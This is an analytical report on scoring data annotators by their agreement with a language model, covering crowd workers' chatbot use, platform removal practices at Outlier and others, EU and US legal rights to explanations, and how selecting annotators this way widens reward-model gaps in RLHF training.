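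Feedback can have the same effect on annotators who are trying to be honest. Suppose a platform marks a label as wrong whenever it differs from the model's. An annotator who labels twenty quoted insults as harmless and is corrected each time will probably conclude that the buyer counts quotations as hateful. They then apply this rule, even though nobody at the company chose it.

The makeup of the workforce can also change, even if no annotator labels differently. For example, a buyer might have 900 annotators with an expected agreement of 86% and 100 who are equally careful but dissent more often, with an expected agreement of 79%. If the buyer checks 50 items per annotator and removes everyone who scores below 80%, each check removes about 8% of the larger group and half of the dissenters. After three checks without new hires, the dissenters' share of the workforce falls from 10% to just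 under 2%. If pay rose with agreement, some dissenters would probably leave earlier because they would earn less than colleagues for the same work. Average agreement with the model rises as dissenters leave, and a buyer could easily mistake this for better work.

The evidence for these routes is uneven. Researchers have measured chatbot use directly, as described below. Guessing follows from the theory but may be rare in practice. The closest evidence on feedback comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, which found that labels matched GPT-4's much more closely when people reviewed its suggestions. This shows that people follow an answer they can see, but not that feedback has a lasting effect on how they label. A buyer who removes low scorers necessarily loses dissenters, but the size of the loss depends on the threshold and on who replaces them.

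Liu and colleagues' experiment on Prolific tied a bonus to questions a model selected. But the comparison group could earn the same bonus on explicit attention checks, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus changed anyone's labels. The selected pairs also had clear answers, so honest annotators and those conforming to the model would give the same labels. To measure conformity, an experimenter would have to pay one group for matching a model and another for matching trusted answers, then compare the groups on items the model gets wrong.

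### How many annotators use a chatbot

The first estimates of how often crowd workers use LLMs came within a year of ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical abstract. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human ones written for an earlier study, and checked its results against records of copying and pasting. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries came from an LLM.

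A month later, some of the same researchers found a similar rate of LLM use on Prolific, about a third. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) then tested ways to reduce it with 720 workers. Estimated use fell from 27.6% with no restrictions to 15.9% when they directly asked workers not to use LLMs and showed the abstract as an image. Of 31 workers whose timing or pasted text revealed that they had used ChatGPT, only 11 admitted it.

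Newer estimates of LLM use vary widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms, with about 50 people on each. They suspected LLM use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They suspected anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open question, or said they had used an LLM. Nobody could confirm these suspicions, and Mechanical Turk had other problems, since 40.8% of its participants had closely related internet addresses. On Prolific, asking people not to use AI reduced suspected use to zero.

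All three studies asked people to write. An annotator who only has to choose between two buttons saves less by using a chatbot, and may find it quicker to click without reading. There is a hint of this in Xu and Malkin's survey, where only 67.4% of suspected LLM users correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answer easily, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. The researchers think some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest inattentively.

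A bonus for matching the model could change that calculation. Random clicking on yes-or-no items matches the model half the time, so it earns about half of the bonuses, while pasting the items into a chatbot earns nearly all of them. Some annotators who would have clicked randomly would then copy a chatbot's labels instead. The copied labels may well be more accurate than random ones, but they would give the buyer little that the model couldn't have provided directly. This is an inference, since none of the three studies varied pay or followed the same workforce over time.

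### Paying for what platforms punish

Platforms dismiss people for using chatbots. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their positions for using AI, and one contractor who had used it shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts forbid using LLMs to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

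The contractors who review other people's work may not use AI either, even for grammar or translation. An internal document that Cox obtained also forbids AI detection tools because they are unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern, including repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and may not tell suspected workers what raised the suspicion.

Most of these signs appear only in written work. A copied choice between A and B looks the same as an honest one, and annotators can hide how quickly they answered by waiting a minute before clicking.

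Scoring annotators by agreement with a model makes this worse because it gives a good record to those who copy the model. With 50 checked items at $2 per match, an annotator who secretly copies the buyer's own model earns $100, while a careful annotator with 86% expected agreement averages $86. The company would dismiss the copier if it knew, yet the copier gets the top quality score. Any company that dismisses annotators for copying a model but also scores them by agreement with it would face this conflict. The conflict isn't documented, since Cox doesn't report that OpenAI or Mercor scores contractors this way.

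The score does detect some bad conduct. Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the models' training. Someone doing this would disagree with a decent model far more often than a careful annotator would.

### Scoring what the model can't supply

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, also have an LLM label the items, but they give annotators credit only for agreeing with other annotators in ways that the LLM's labels don't explain.

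The method uses two comments that the LLM gave the same label, such as "hateful". The annotator gains a point if their label for the first comment matches a colleague's label for that comment, and loses a point if it matches the colleague's label for the second. Someone who copies the LLM answers "hateful" to both, so their gains and losses cancel out on average. A careful annotator notices differences between the two comments that the colleague also notices, so they gain more points than they lose on average.

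The researchers tested this on the MultiPref comparisons that Jha also used, replacing some of the real annotators with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, others answered at random, and others mostly gave the dataset's most common label. The researchers measured the probability that each method scores a real annotator higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Plain agreement with other annotators reached 0.65, Dawid–Skene 0.68 and the new method 0.85. In the worst tenth of the simulations, the first two fell to about 0.4, so they ranked cheats above real annotators more often than not. The new method stayed at 0.77 or above in nine tenths of the simulations.

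The test favors the method because the simulated copiers and the buyer both used GPT-4. When they use different models, the buyer's labels explain less of what the copiers have in common. Traditional methods often do better when none of the cheats use an LLM. The new method also needs several annotators per item, and it still gave some real annotators lower scores than the average cheat.

It also can't be relied on to catch the annotator from the opening example, who reads the item, forms an opinion and then decides whether to submit it. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for realistic conditions covers only people who, on any given item, either answer honestly or put in no effort. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching people who blend their own judgment with an LLM's answer may require many trusted labels.

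### When conforming has little to offer

Most annotators probably know very little about the buyer's model, which largely removes the incentive to conform. An annotator who is 70% sure of A and knows only that the model is right about 90% of the time should expect it to choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The honest answer, A, would then earn the bonus about twice as often as the other answer. Keeping the model secret and not revealing its answer after each item should help preserve this ignorance, but annotators then can't contest the model's wrong answers.

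A buyer can also score annotators only on clear items, as Liu and colleagues' theory of gold questions recommends. This removes most of the reason to guess what the model will choose. If 95% of attentive people would choose the official answer, an annotator will rarely do better by submitting something they don't believe. Close calls don't count, so answering them honestly doesn't reduce an annotator's pay. But annotators have to know this, because gold questions are supposed to look like ordinary work, and a cautious person might otherwise try to match the model on every item.

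These arguments are good against guessing, and scoring only clear items should also protect many dissenters from removal. They are very weak against copying, because a chatbot's answers will usually pass on clear items too. To tell a copier from a careful annotator, the buyer needs items that careful people get right and chatbots get wrong, with official answers that don't come from a similar model.

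## Removing annotators: what platforms disclose and what the law requires

An annotator can contest a low score only if they know it exists and what it measures. Annotation companies tell their workers little about either. Scale AI, which owns the freelance platform Outlier, tells customers that models check every annotation, but its guidelines don't cover whether workers can lose their accounts for disagreeing with those models.

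### How Outlier checks its annotators

Outlier's freelancers write prompts, grade chatbot responses and do similar work for AI companies. According to Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), AI agents check each annotation against the project's quality rules, and human experts review edge cases. Scale requires the agents to match expert reviewers before it uses them. Other models estimate whether an LLM wrote a response, look for suspicious behaviour and filter out spam. A "contributor-project fit model" uses people's backgrounds and past work to decide which projects to offer them.

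An agent that checks labels can penalize annotators for disagreeing with it, just as a model that produces its own labels can. If the agent misreads a rule, it will reject the work of annotators who read the rule correctly. Counting its verdicts for each annotator would produce a model-agreement score. Scale doesn't say whether it keeps such a count or removes anyone because of it. Even if annotators keep their accounts, the fit model might lead to fewer offers for those whose work the agents often reject.

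An earlier Scale AI job advert listed benchmark tests, machine learning models and heuristics as ways to measure contributors' quality. A Scale AI explainer also lists inter-rater reliability (agreement among annotators). So Scale uses models to assess people, but those models might measure signs such as typing speed rather than whether a label matches a prediction.

Scale AI has published some error rates for model checks on expert-level questions. Its post on what it calls autoraters describes a method in which two language models each solve a problem and debate any disagreement, and a third model gives the verdict. On Scale's own dataset, the debate method caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. But it also flagged correct answers more often, by 29 percentage points on average across the test sets.

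Scale considers this tradeoff worthwhile, and for checking answers it may be. But the flags would be much less reliable as evidence against an annotator. Suppose 9% of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the debate flags 82% of the wrong ones and 29% of the right ones. It would flag about 74 wrong answers and 264 right ones, so almost four in five flags would be on correct answers. At Scale, a human expert reviews the answers after the models do, which protects annotators if Scale judges them only by the expert's verdict.

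Scale also tried giving experts the models' feedback while they worked. About 15% of them engaged with it, and 87% of that group changed a wrong answer to a right one. Scale did not show them the correct answer, to avoid biasing them. Annotators who see such feedback at least learn that a model has flagged their answer while they can still respond.

### What Outlier tells the people it removes

Under its *Community Guidelines*, Outlier can block people who break the rules from tasks or disable their accounts. The rules require careful work and forbid sharing accounts or using bots and outside tools without permission. They don't describe a quality score, a threshold or a way to appeal.

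Outlier's help article *Why have my projects been disabled or removed?* lists "significant drops in accuracy or numerous bad reviews" as grounds for permanent removal from a project, and warns that poor work on several projects may lead to fewer opportunities. Software scores the entry assessments, and people who fail can't retake them or find out which answers fell short. The article also apologizes that Outlier can't explain why a particular project disappeared.

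The same wording appears in Outlier's *Contributor Facing FAQs*, which adds that an automatic system matches people to projects and that staff can't change the match on request. Both texts are on Zendesk sites that don't appear to be Outlier's own help centre, so they may be drafts or out of date. Neither defines "accuracy". It could be the share of gold questions answered correctly, the share of work that human reviewers accept, or the share that an AI agent accepts.

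Outlier has an appeal process for deactivated accounts. Its *Reddit Escalations* form is for people who found the company through Reddit. They must first email support with details of their case, then wait four days before submitting the form with their ticket number. The form excludes complaints about a lack of work and requests for different projects, so someone who lost their account could use it, but someone who stopped getting offers because of a low score could not.

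Remotasks, another Scale platform, makes a somewhat firmer promise. It commits in its *Community Guidelines* to notifying people in advance, when feasible, about changes to rating systems and account policies. Annotators would learn about a new scoring method, but not how they did under it.

Workers describe much less orderly removals. A petition, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, alleges that Outlier closed hundreds of accounts without warning, explanation or appeal, and kept money that people had earned. DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, says Outlier's terms let the platform suspend or terminate an account at any time without notice. Neither source links the closures to disagreement with a model. An unexplained closure isn't evidence of such a link, since a platform could also close an account without explanation because of suspected fraud,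 VPN use or a false alarm from a cheating detector.

### What annotators know about their scores

In September 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results of a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and longer interviews with 15 of them. The union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), ran the survey with the advocacy group TechEquity. The respondents worked for 28 companies, including Scale AI, GlobalLogic, Telus, Appen, Mercor and DataAnnotation.

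In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made it completely clear which metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing. Another 50% found the metrics somewhat unclear, and 36% found them very unclear. About 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension.

The researchers recruited through union members, social media and worker networks, which probably attracted workers with complaints, so the percentages may be too high for the industry as a whole. The percentages also combine all 28 companies, so they don't show how any one company scores workers.

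The interviews are more useful for seeing what goes wrong. A reviewer with no expertise in business marked down a response by a former Outlier worker who was an expert in it. The worker could appeal, but managers often advised people to raise their average by doing more good tasks instead. That is reasonable advice for someone who made a random mistake, but it does little for an expert whose reviewers keep making the same mistake, because they will wrongly reject some of the new tasks too. The worker also complained that the company treated subjective projects as objective.

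Another former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of the community guidelines. Support sent what looked like a template reply, and a manager who knew the worker eventually had the account restored. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account and nobody had checked the flag, which is a plausible guess. The case also suggests that reversing a wrong suspension may depend on knowing the right person.

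Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, told the researchers that the platform withholds reasons for suspensions to avoid helping scammers. This concern is real, because someone who learns exactly which behaviour led to a suspension can avoid it next time. But it applies much less to assessing an annotator's labels on ordinary items than to detecting fraud, since telling annotators that they misread a rule mostly helps them follow it.

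A GlobalLogic worker in Texas reported that raters had to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training, using documents that didn't cover many of the AI responses they had to rate. The worker didn't say who or what decided which ratings were accurate. A perfect annotator would miss that target if the answer key were wrong on 4% of items.

One Telus worker says managers rate people each week on quality-control tasks but don't train them for the harder work. TELUS Digital's job advert *Content Reviewer* mentions only "standard quality assurance checks".

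AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, contacted more than 200 data workers and conducted over 50 long interviews with people who had worked for Outlier and its competitors. Most of its findings concern pay. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in India describes comparing pairs of model answers for about three days and earning some $20 to $30. Outlier then emailed to say the worker had breached its policy, suspended the account and paid nothing. It never properly explained the breach. When AlgorithmWatch put its accusations of unpaid work to Outlier, the company replied but didn't answer the specific questions.

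Here is what the companies' documents and the workers' accounts establish about scoring and removal:

| Company | What it checks | What can follow | Removal for disagreeing with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier (Scale AI) | Entry assessments, accuracy and reviews; AI agents check each annotation | Fewer offers, loss of a project or account | Unknown; no document links the agents' verdicts to removal |
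| Appen | Accuracy on gold questions | Removal from the job and replacement of the labels | Not part of the documented system, unless a buyer enters a model's answers as gold |
| GlobalLogic | Accuracy, with a 97% target according to one worker | Not stated | Unknown; the worker didn't say what the company compares ratings with |
| TELUS Digital | Weekly quality-control tasks, according to one worker | Not stated | Unknown |
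| Mercor | Whether people used an LLM to do the work | Removal | Not mentioned in Cox's investigation |

DataAnnotation is missing because the survey combines its workers with those of other platforms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists DataAnnotation with Mercor and Outlier among the middlemen that supply specialists to AI companies.

None of these workers alleges that a company removed them for disagreeing with a model. Most would have no way of knowing, because someone told only that their accuracy fell can't tell whether a person or a model scored the work.

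### The dispute at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, owned by Hitachi, employs people to rate and rewrite the answers of Google's AI products. It began recruiting "super raters" with advanced degrees or specialist experience in 2023 and eventually had as many as 2,000. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), a summary of a WIRED investigation, reports that direct employees earned $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontracted workers earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

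Workers began to organize over pay and conditions. Fortune (2025) reported in February on a labour complaint about GlobalLogic's restrictions on discussing pay. Ricardo Levario, a team leader, said the company had introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and benefits. In August, GlobalLogic and its subcontractors laid off more than 200 people without warning. Many of the workers suspected retaliation, and at least two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organize.

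One of those laid off, Andrew Lauzon, asked for a reason and was told only that the project was in "ramp-down". This could have been true, since annotation projects often end suddenly. But it was too general for him to check, and he could have been told the same thing if the layoff had been over performance or union activity.

Documents that WIRED saw suggest another reason for ending the work. GlobalLogic appeared to be using the raters' judgments to train a Google system that could replace them by rating responses automatically. If the system worked well enough, the company would need fewer raters, however good their ratings were.

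The remaining raters could also be scored by their agreement with a model trained this way, which would tend to lower the scores of those who don't share the majority's mistakes. WIRED's findings, as Goreja reports them, don't include this use, and the layoffs shouldn't be taken as evidence of it.

Google replied that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, that those companies were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic had not commented when Goreja's article appeared. This division of responsibility could make a score harder to contest. Google may set the standard and build the automatic rater, GlobalLogic may compute the score, and a subcontractor may send the termination email, so none of them may have the full explanation.

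### The complaints against Scale AI

On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers and accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of their personal data and forcing them through invasive biometric checks.

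*Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that someone could reconstruct a video of the whole work session from the resulting file. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook also ran on the platform.

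*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports noyb's allegation that four contributors asked Scale for their personal data and got no answer. The lack of an answer matters most for anyone who wants to see a quality score, because such a request is the main way to get one. The group also wants regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, which could reveal what goes into the fit model, including whether it uses the AI agents' verdicts.

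Popular AI groups the complaints into trackers, identity checks and unanswered requests. It doesn't list a claim that Outlier scores people by their agreement with a model or removes them for disagreeing.

Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said it discloses its practices, that contributors agree to them, and that monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' confidential material and ensures correct payment. No regulator had found a breach when Popular AI published its account on November 3.

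The dispute has drawn attention to one automated route to removal that Scale does document. Some Outlier projects require a tool that captures the worker's screen about once a minute. Popular AI reports that under Scale's notice of August 2026, automated detections from this tool can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. The notice covers workers' on-screen activity rather than the labels they choose, but it shows that Scale reserves the right to act against workers based on software's findings, which European law regulates.

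### When European law treats a removal as automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a US company that monitors people's behaviour in the EU, even if the company has no office there. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The guide *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists three exceptions to the rule: decisions that the law authorizes, decisions that a contract makes necessary, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. (The UK's version of the regulation began as a copy of the EU's, but Parliament loosened this rule in 2025.) A company that relies on a contract or on consent still has to let people give their side, contest the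 decision and get a human to intervene.

Many companies would answer that a person makes the final decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined that argument in April 2023, in ruling on several cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that, on the evidence, this human involvement was not much more than symbolic. Uber had not heard the drivers' side before deciding. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions.

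The equivalent in annotation would be a manager who removes the lowest scorers on a list without reading any of their work. To make a real decision, the manager would have to read some of the disputed items and be able to overrule the score.

Companies could also try to separate the score from the decision, for example by having the buyer compute the score and the platform remove the annotator. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa (C-634/21). It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a buyer that sends a platform a list of low scorers may be making an Article 22 decision, even though the platform removes them.

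Whether a removal is significant enough depends on the person's circumstances. Losing an account that provides most of someone's income almost certainly qualifies, but losing one project while ten others remain open may not. A slow decline in offers would be even harder to prove.

### Notice and reasons

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people get a copy of their personal data and find out why a company uses it, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. For automated decisions under Article 22, the company must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

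In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that the customer might not be able to pay. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. A complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it. The court suggested that it might help to explain how much different data would have changed the outcome.

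That suggestion suits annotation well. An annotator who is told "You matched our model on 39 of 50 comments and needed 40, and seven of your eleven mismatches were comments that quote an insult" knows what to contest. They would learn almost nothing from "Your quality score was 0.78" or from the CROWDLAB formulas.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. In the Austrian case, the court ruled that a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Amsterdam court had already rejected similar objections from Uber and Ola. Its Ola ruling is especially relevant to scoring because it required Ola to disclose information about the "fraud probability scores" it kept on drivers.

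The EU's Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, adds duties for companies that organize paid work through digital platforms and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. These duties cover work done entirely online and protect self-employed people as well as employees. A platform must tell people about such systems by their first working day and disclose the main parameters behind decisions and the grounds for restricting, suspending or terminating an account. If agreement with a model is one of those parameters, the platform should therefore disclose it before anyone gets a low score.

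When a platform suspends or terminates an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day this takes effect. People can also demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system took *or supported*. This right is considerably broader than Article 22, because a platform can't avoid it by having a manager approve the result.

The help article that doesn't explain why a project disappeared would fall well short of these standards if the project ended because of someone's score. The September version of Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets people access and correct their data where local law provides for this. It says the company uses people's activity to suggest tasks, on the basis of its legitimate interest in finding customers the most qualified people. It doesn't mention quality scores or automated decisions about accounts. Scale published a newer version in March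 2026.

### Human review and correction

The directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The GDPR in some cases lets a company have software decide first and involve a person only afterwards, but the directive doesn't allow this for removals. Platforms must also have enough competent staff to oversee automated systems, give those staff the authority to override the systems, and protect them from punishment for doing so.

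An annotator can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a reasoned reply. If the decision infringed the annotator's rights, the platform has to correct it within two weeks of that reply or, if it can't, offer adequate compensation.

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. An annotator's rights under it now depend on what their country has passed. If a state is late, people generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The GDPR applies without national legislation, so it remains the better basis for a claim in a country without new rules.

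The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but this right is poorly suited to disputing a score. In *Nowak* (C-434/16), a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The candidate could therefore see them, but couldn't use the right to correction to change wrong answers afterwards. The right covers mistakes such as mixing up two candidates' scripts.

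The same distinction would apply to annotation. If the platform credited someone else's labels to an annotator, it has to fix that. If it correctly recorded that the annotator matched the model on 39 of 50 items, there is nothing to correct, even if the model was wrong on the other 11. The annotator would have a better argument if the platform had recorded the same figure as "accuracy: 78%", because agreement with the model doesn't establish how accurate the annotator's work is. No court appears to have decided this, and a platform could argue that "accuracy" is its name for the measure.

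### Fewer rights in the United States

No general federal law in the United States requires a company to tell workers why it removed them or to show them their quality scores. Most private employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal, such as discrimination. Freelancers' rights come mostly from their contracts, which the platform writes.

Federal labour law protects employees who discuss pay or organize together, and the complaints against GlobalLogic were based on this protection. It would help a rater who could show that a low score was a pretext for punishing union activity, but not one who scored low only because the model was wrong. It also doesn't cover genuine independent contractors.

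California has gone further than most states. Since 2023, its privacy law has let workers and contractors request their personal information from larger companies. Rules the state's privacy agency finalized in 2025 will also require companies, from January 2027, to give notice when they use automated technology for significant decisions, which include assigning work and ending it. People can then ask how the technology reached its result. These rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a company can avoid them by having a person genuinely review each decision, which would also be good for annotators.

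Two annotators on the same project, one in Vienna and one in Texas, might give the same labels, get the same score and receive the same email. The annotator in Vienna could demand the data and take the platform to a regulator if it refused, but the one in Texas would probably have to rely on the platform's own appeal form.

### What a removed annotator could ask to see

Suppose the annotator in Vienna labels comments as hateful or harmless. The platform checks 50 of them against a model, finds 39 matches and closes the account because the threshold is 80%. The email mentions only "quality concerns". The annotator could make these requests:

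| Request | A useful answer | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The score and what it measures | "39 of 50 labels matched those of a language model; the threshold was 40" | GDPR Article 15 |
| The checked labels | The annotator's 50 labels, with the verdict on each | GDPR Article 15; *Nowak* |
| How the score led to removal | "One more match would have kept the account open" | GDPR Article 15, if the decision was automated; the directive, if the score only supported it |
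| Who received the score | The name of the buyer, if the platform shared it | GDPR Article 15 |
| Who made the decision | A named contact, and what that person looked at | The directive; GDPR Article 22, if nobody reviewed it |
| A fresh review | A reasoned reply about the disputed items | The directive; GDPR Article 22 |

The buyer's name matters because the buyer may have run the model and kept the results. Outlier uses code names for its projects, and most of the workers AlgorithmWatch interviewed didn't know who the buyers were. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case against the Austrian postal service (C-154/21) that people can normally find out exactly who has received their data, not just the type of company. An annotator who learns the buyer's name this way could send the buyer the same request.

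The comments are harder to get. In *Nowak*, the court excluded the exam questions from the candidate's personal data, and a platform could argue that gold questions or a client's confidential text should be excluded too. But a list of 50 verdicts would be close to useless without the comments. The annotator could argue that some of the text is necessary to understand the data, and a regulator might allow access with names and other sensitive details removed.

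Platforms have a fair reason to keep human-written gold questions secret. But a model can label any comment, so a platform that uses a model can reveal 50 old comments with their labels and check annotators on different ones next time. Annotators might still study the disclosed labels to learn how the model behaves. The platform could reduce this risk by disclosing the labels only to annotators it has removed, though some would probably share them.

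Suppose the platform does provide the comments, and seven of the eleven mismatches quote an insult in order to criticize it. A reviewer reads all eleven and decides that the annotator was right on five of the seven. The annotator's score rises from 78% to 88%, well above the threshold. Checking only the mismatches can never lower a score, so the platform would be justified in checking some of the matches too. Even if the reviewer changed no verdicts, careful annotators fairly often get 39 out of 50 by chance.

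All this depends on the platform answering. If it ignores the request, as noyb alleges Scale did with four contributors, the annotator can complain to the Austrian regulator or go to court. Either may take months or years, and the account stays closed in the meantime. For someone who earned $30 from three days of work, pursuing the case would hardly be worth the effort unless a union or a group like noyb took it on.

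## What selecting annotators by model agreement does to reward model training data

When a platform closes an annotator's account because of a low model-agreement score, the buyer stops getting that person's labels. The remaining labels agree with the model more than labels from the full workforce would have, and the next reward model is trained on them.

### From removed annotators to a larger reward gap

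Suppose 100 careful annotators compare two chatbot responses, X and Y. Both are accurate, X is longer, and 70 people prefer it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability $P$ of choosing X depends only on the gap $g$ between the two responses' rewards. During training, every choice of X pushes the gap up and every choice of Y pushes it down. They balance when $P$ equals the share of people who chose X, which gives

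$$g = \ln\frac{n_X}{n_Y} = \ln\frac{70}{30} = 0.85$$

Now suppose the buyer scores annotators against a model that favours long responses, and removes half of the 30 people who prefer Y. Y's share falls from 30% to 15 out of 85, or 17.6%. The new reward model's gap between X and Y grows to ln(70/15) = 1.54, even though no annotator's preference has changed.

If a share $s_X$ of the people who prefer X and a share $s_Y$ of those who prefer Y keep their accounts, the gap changes by $\ln(s_X/s_Y)$, so removing both groups at the same rate leaves it unchanged. A check could plausibly remove half of a group whose expected agreement is just below the threshold. In the earlier example with a threshold of 80%, one check removed half of the dissenters and 8% of everyone else. Those rates would add ln(0.92/0.5) = 0.61 to the gap, compared with 0.69 if the check removed half of the dissenters and no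 one else.

Selection can also reverse the majority preference. If 56 of the 100 people preferred Y and the model predicted X, removing half of the 56 would leave 44 people for X and 28 for Y. The reward model would then learn to score X higher, even though most of the original 100 people preferred Y.

All this assumes that the same people dissent each time, as they might if they dislike long answers. If each annotator instead preferred Y on a random 30% of contested comparisons, those who passed a check would choose Y just as often in the next batch.

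*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines shifts in judgment that annotators share because of their working conditions, argues that neural networks tolerate random label errors much better than systematic errors, which all point the same way. Removing annotators who share a taste creates systematic errors, and collecting more labels from the annotators who remain won't fix them.

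The larger gap's effect on the language model depends on how strongly training penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. Developers usually reward high scores and apply this penalty with strength $\beta$. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of writing X rather than Y by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the gap. If the model originally wrote both equally often and $\beta$ is 0.5, it would write Y about 16% of the time with the original gap and 4% with the larger one. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it would almost never write Y in either case.

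Keeping the dissenters therefore doesn't guarantee that their preference survives. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that methods designed for diverse preferences can still lose that diversity if they select one answer from several acceptable ones.

### When the new model grades the next pool

The buyer may use the new reward model to score annotators again. If the same workforce continues without new hires, and each check removes half of the remaining people who prefer Y, the numbers develop like this:

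| Checks so far | Prefer X | Prefer Y (expected) | Y's share | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 70 | 15 | 17.6% | 1.54 |
| 2 | 70 | 7.5 | 9.7% | 2.23 |
| 3 | 70 | 3.75 | 5.1% | 2.93 |

Repeated checks against the old model would cause the same decline, so retraining isn't the cause. If the buyer instead recruits 100 new people each time, Y's share after each check stays at about 17.6%, because the old and new models both choose X and a score that only counts matches removes dissenters at the same rate.

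The retrained model lowers dissenting annotators' scores further if the scheme uses its confidence. Some schemes, including part of CROWDLAB's, score annotators by the probability that the model gives to their label. Under the first reward model, choosing X scores 0.70 and choosing Y scores 0.30. Under the retrained model, the same choices score 0.82 and 0.18.

Gold questions can have the same problem. Liu, Cai and colleagues select them by a certainty score, which is the distance between the model's probability and 0.5. For this comparison, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.32. A buyer who requires a certainty of at least 0.3 would have left the comparison out before and would now include it as a gold question. Annotators who prefer Y would then fail it, even though it has no right answer.

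This loop comes from a calculation, and no published study seems to have followed it through a real workforce. Its speed would depend mainly on how many contested comparisons each check contains and whether new hires replace the annotators who leave.

### What a buyer gains by removing bad labels

Spam pulls the reward gap towards zero, while selecting annotators by model agreement widens it. If a fifth of the labels in the example were coin flips, X's share would be 66% instead of 70% and the gap would be 0.66. Removing the spam would restore the gap to 0.85, a real improvement. Removing dissenters would then raise it to 1.54. The buyer sees a stronger training signal in both cases, so a larger gap isn't evidence that the people removed were careless.

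*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how wrong labels affect a language model trained on them. It treated a large reward model's preferences as the truth, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained a small language model on them. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, a ten-point increase in the error rate lowered the model's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong.

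They also tried dropping pairs whose two responses had similar true rewards. This helped when the errors were concentrated on those pairs, even at a setting that discarded more than half of the data. It did not help when the errors were spread evenly over all pairs. The filter also used the same reward model that defined the true rewards, which no buyer has.

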